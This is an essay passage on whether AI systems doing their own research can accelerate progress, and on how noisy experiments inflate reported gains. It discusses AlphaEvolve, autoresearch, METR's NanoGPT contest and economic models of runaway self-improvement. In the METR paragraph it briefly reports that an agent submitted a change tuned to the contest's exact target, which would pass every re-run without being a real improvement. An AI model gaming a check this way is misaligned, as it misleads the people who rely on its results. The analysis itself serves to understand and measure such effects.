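Developers' published results are most convincing where the gains are large and easy to remeasure. Google reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that evolves programs, made an important computing routine used in training Gemini 23% faster and found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Engineers can time the routine repeatedly, and random variation is unlikely to explain a 23% gain.

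Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* project, from March 2026, is closer to the loops in Hu and Tang's experiments. An agent spent about two days changing a program that trains a small language model, with about five minutes of training per attempt. According to Cunningham and Shetty, it tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by about 11%.

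The number of surviving changes is weak evidence of real improvement by itself. If none of the 700 changes did anything and each had a 3% chance of looking like an improvement, about 20 would have passed. The agent also kept new *random seeds*, the numbers that determine the arbitrary choices in a training run, and a better score from a new seed is usually luck.

Karpathy said that the gains from the changes were real and that they added up. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a secondary account, reports that the changes also worked on a model with twice as many layers. The agent had selected them on the shallower model, so the result on the deeper one is rough confirmation that the gains were real.

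METR's NanoGPT experiment shows why such a test needs to change more than the random noise. The two best agents' changes had survived more than 40 re-runs, but the contest's maintainer reviewed them and estimated that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's were worth adopting. One rejected change stopped updating part of the network once the model came within a tiny distance of the required quality. This saved time in the contest, but it depended on the exact target, so it would have passed every re-run with the same target.

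Testing was also the main cost in most runs of the experiment, with 70% to 90% of the spending going on training experiments rather than on the language model that proposed them. METR thinks its setup was wasteful because the agents had constant access to 32 GPUs, and it expects a better setup to cost much less. The contributors it interviewed had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one said ideas were the bottleneck.

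Developers' figures for their own research mostly don't measure how many of the adopted changes would still look like improvements in a new test. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, and that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. It also reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

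The companies' formal tests of research ability are small. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* notes that Anthropic has its models optimize a training program on a machine without GPUs, and OpenAI uses a NanoGPT task with one GPU for less than a day. Prime Intellect, which provides computing for AI research, ran 153 attempts across 18 models on a related task, several per model, with some lasting eight days. Repeated attempts can separate a model's skill from one lucky run, as long as the comparison uses the average attempt and not the best.

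### Does the brake prevent acceleration?

Some writers expect self-improvement to become very fast. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading AI company will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of them AI agents. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues argue in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that models which build better models may over time set off an "intelligence explosion".

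In the normal model, more proposers produce more candidates, but once a fixed testing budget is split among more than the optimal number, extra candidates lower the winner's true gain. If the budget also grows tenfold, the best achievable gain in the running example rises from 3.1 points to about 4.5.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to assess whether this kind of limit matters in the long run. It defines *algorithmic efficiency* as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given ability. Higher efficiency produces more capable models, which help find further efficiency gains. Acceleration sustains itself if a 1% rise in efficiency increases the rate of discovery by more than 1%, with the number of researchers and the supply of computing power held fixed.

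They estimate that the condition holds if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results, makes research at least 15% more productive. To estimate the actual figure, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them four times as productive. The index rose 16 points between early 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is not currently strong enough, though it appears to be strengthening.

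In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They discuss limits from shortages of data and computing power, and from gains confined to particular algorithms or to research skills. Phil Trammell, another of the paper's authors, argues in a July 2026 report for the research institute Epoch AI that limits on running research in parallel could delay a runaway process even after AI does the research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites his report.

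The closest the model comes to the optimizer's curse is allowing that computing power for experiments may be a bottleneck. Its condition for acceleration also implies, though Cunningham and colleagues don't draw this inference, that losing a constant fraction of each gain slows self-improvement without determining whether it accelerates. For example, if noise always wastes a quarter of the gain, discovery is a quarter slower at every level of efficiency, but a 1% rise in efficiency still speeds up discovery by the same percentage as it would without noise.

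If the loss from noise grows as efficiency rises, it can determine the outcome of repeated self-improvement. For example, if the proposal spread fell from 2 points to 0.5 while algorithmic efficiency rose tenfold, and noise therefore cut discovery by a further factor of 2.2, each 1% rise in efficiency would increase discovery by about 0.34 percentage points less than it would without the noise. That is a large reduction when the increase has to exceed 1%. The tenfold rise is only an illustration, and nobody has measured how the spread changes with efficiency.

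The curse may also slow some parts of AI research and not others. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which AI improves only one of two necessary steps. If each step uses half the computing power, cutting one step's use to almost nothing only doubles overall efficiency, and progress then depends on the other step. The researchers expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to verify. If the remaining step needs resource-intensive tests, the noise would be greatest in the step that limits progress.

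The estimated return on research effort already includes part of this loss. It is calculated from past progress, roughly a tripling of efficiency each year for a tripling of effort, and human researchers made that progress by choosing among ideas on the basis of noisy experiments. The estimate would be lower only if AI systems lost more to the curse than those researchers did, for instance by trying many more ideas per experiment or working on smaller improvements.
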